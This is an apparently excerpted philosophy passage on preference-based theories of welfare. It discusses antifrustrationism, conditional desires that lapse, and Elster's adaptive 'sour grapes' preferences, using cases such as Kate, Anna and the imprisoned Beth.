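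Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends antifrustrationism, the view that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference. In one of his examples, we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish the tree were red. It is hard to see what good this does her. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his conclusion: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." Antifrustrationism has plausible implications for the cases of Kate, Gertrude and Parfit's addict.

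But Fehige's view also implies that no life can be better than neutral, and he accepts that even one frustrated preference puts a life below neutral. Peter Singer once suggested avoiding this by adding a fixed amount to the value of every life, though he conceded that it looked arbitrary. Hemmerich adds the case of Anna, who is so depressed that her only desire is to lie in bed all day. She gets to do so, and on Fehige's view her life could not be better. A defender could say that Anna probably feels terrible and wants to stop feeling that way, but that would give her a second desire, which the case rules out.

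Some desires are impossible to satisfy only because of how a theory of welfare counts them. In *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, Skow describes someone whose other desires leave his welfare at −6 and who also wants, with a strength of 10, to be badly off. Under differentialism, a satisfied desire adds its strength to his welfare and a frustrated one subtracts it. If his desire to be badly off is satisfied, he is at 4, so he isn't badly off and the desire isn't satisfied. If it is frustrated, he is at −16, so he is badly off and the desire is satisfied. Under antifrustrationism, a satisfied desire adds nothing, so he can be badly off and have what he wants.

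### Desires that lapse

A desire can go unfulfilled without being frustrated. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) explains a theory by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley in which a desire has an object and a condition. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled, which means it is neither satisfied nor frustrated. For example, someone may want an ice cream later if he still feels like one. If he doesn't, he loses nothing by going without. A child may want Santa to have a nice Christmas, and the fact that Santa doesn't exist doesn't seem to frustrate her desire either.

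If the man's desire for heroin is conditional on his continuing to crave it, a cure cancels the desire without frustrating it. This would explain why we needn't count a cured man's old cravings against him. Perhaps some desires for impossible things lapse in the same way, because people want those things only if they are possible. The engineer might read Lindemann's proof and lose interest. But a grieving parent's wish for a dead child to come back doesn't lapse when she remembers that it is impossible.

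*Theorizing about Desire* (2008) discusses Liz Harman's objection that many apparently conditional desires are really unconditional ones that the person hasn't thought through. A boy who wants to be a fireman when he grows up may never have considered that he might stop wanting it. The post's reply is that treating his desire as conditional explains why he is no worse off as an adult who does something else. That is a reason to want the theory to be true, but it doesn't show that the boy's desire was conditional. His behaviour wouldn't show it either, since he would stop asking for a toy fire engine whether his desire had been cancelled or he had given up.

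### Learning to want what is possible

In his 1983 book Sour Grapes, the political theorist Jon Elster wrote about people who stop wanting what they can't have. The title refers to the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argued that we shouldn't treat the fox as well off just because he no longer wants what he lacks. The fox's preference adapted to his situation without his noticing, so his contentment doesn't justify an arrangement that keeps the grapes from him. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training yourself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and from learning through experience that you dislike grapes.

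Hemmerich makes a similar argument against antifrustrationism. Beth is in prison and strongly wants to be free. She could probably escape through a tunnel, but another prisoner offers her a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom permanently. If removing a frustrated desire is as good as satisfying it, she should take the pill, because the escape might fail. Most of us would tell her to try the tunnel.

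*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* proposes a view that avoids this result. On this view, satisfying existing preferences is good, but creating new ones and satisfying them does no good for its own sake. Beth's desire to be free then counts in favour of the tunnel, and she can't make up for losing it by acquiring a taste for prison. The post applies the same reasoning to a happily married philosopher who could take a pill that replaced everything he cares about with an easily satisfied passion for reading about science. The addict's morning injections also do no good in themselves on this view. But the view has the same trouble with Anna, because giving her new interests would do her no good in itself.

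A good reply to Elster is that the alternative may be to go on wanting something in vain. If Beth had no tunnel and no hope of release, the pill would look much more attractive. It would be harsh to tell someone who has come to terms with losing the use of his legs that his contentment doesn't count. People's surroundings also shape their wants in harmless ways, as when they prefer the food they grew up with. Taking the pill seems wrong in Beth's case because she would be giving up something she could have had, which isn't true of A's wish about the stars.

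An observer may also wrongly conclude that someone's preferences have adapted. A woman who stays in a badly paid job without complaint may have stopped wanting a better one, or may want one as much as ever but know that there are none. We could find out by offering her one, just as we could test the fox by lowering the grapes. We can't grant the man's wish never to have been injected. If he stops mentioning it after a few years, his doctor can't tell from what he does whether he has stopped wishing it or only stopped talking about it.
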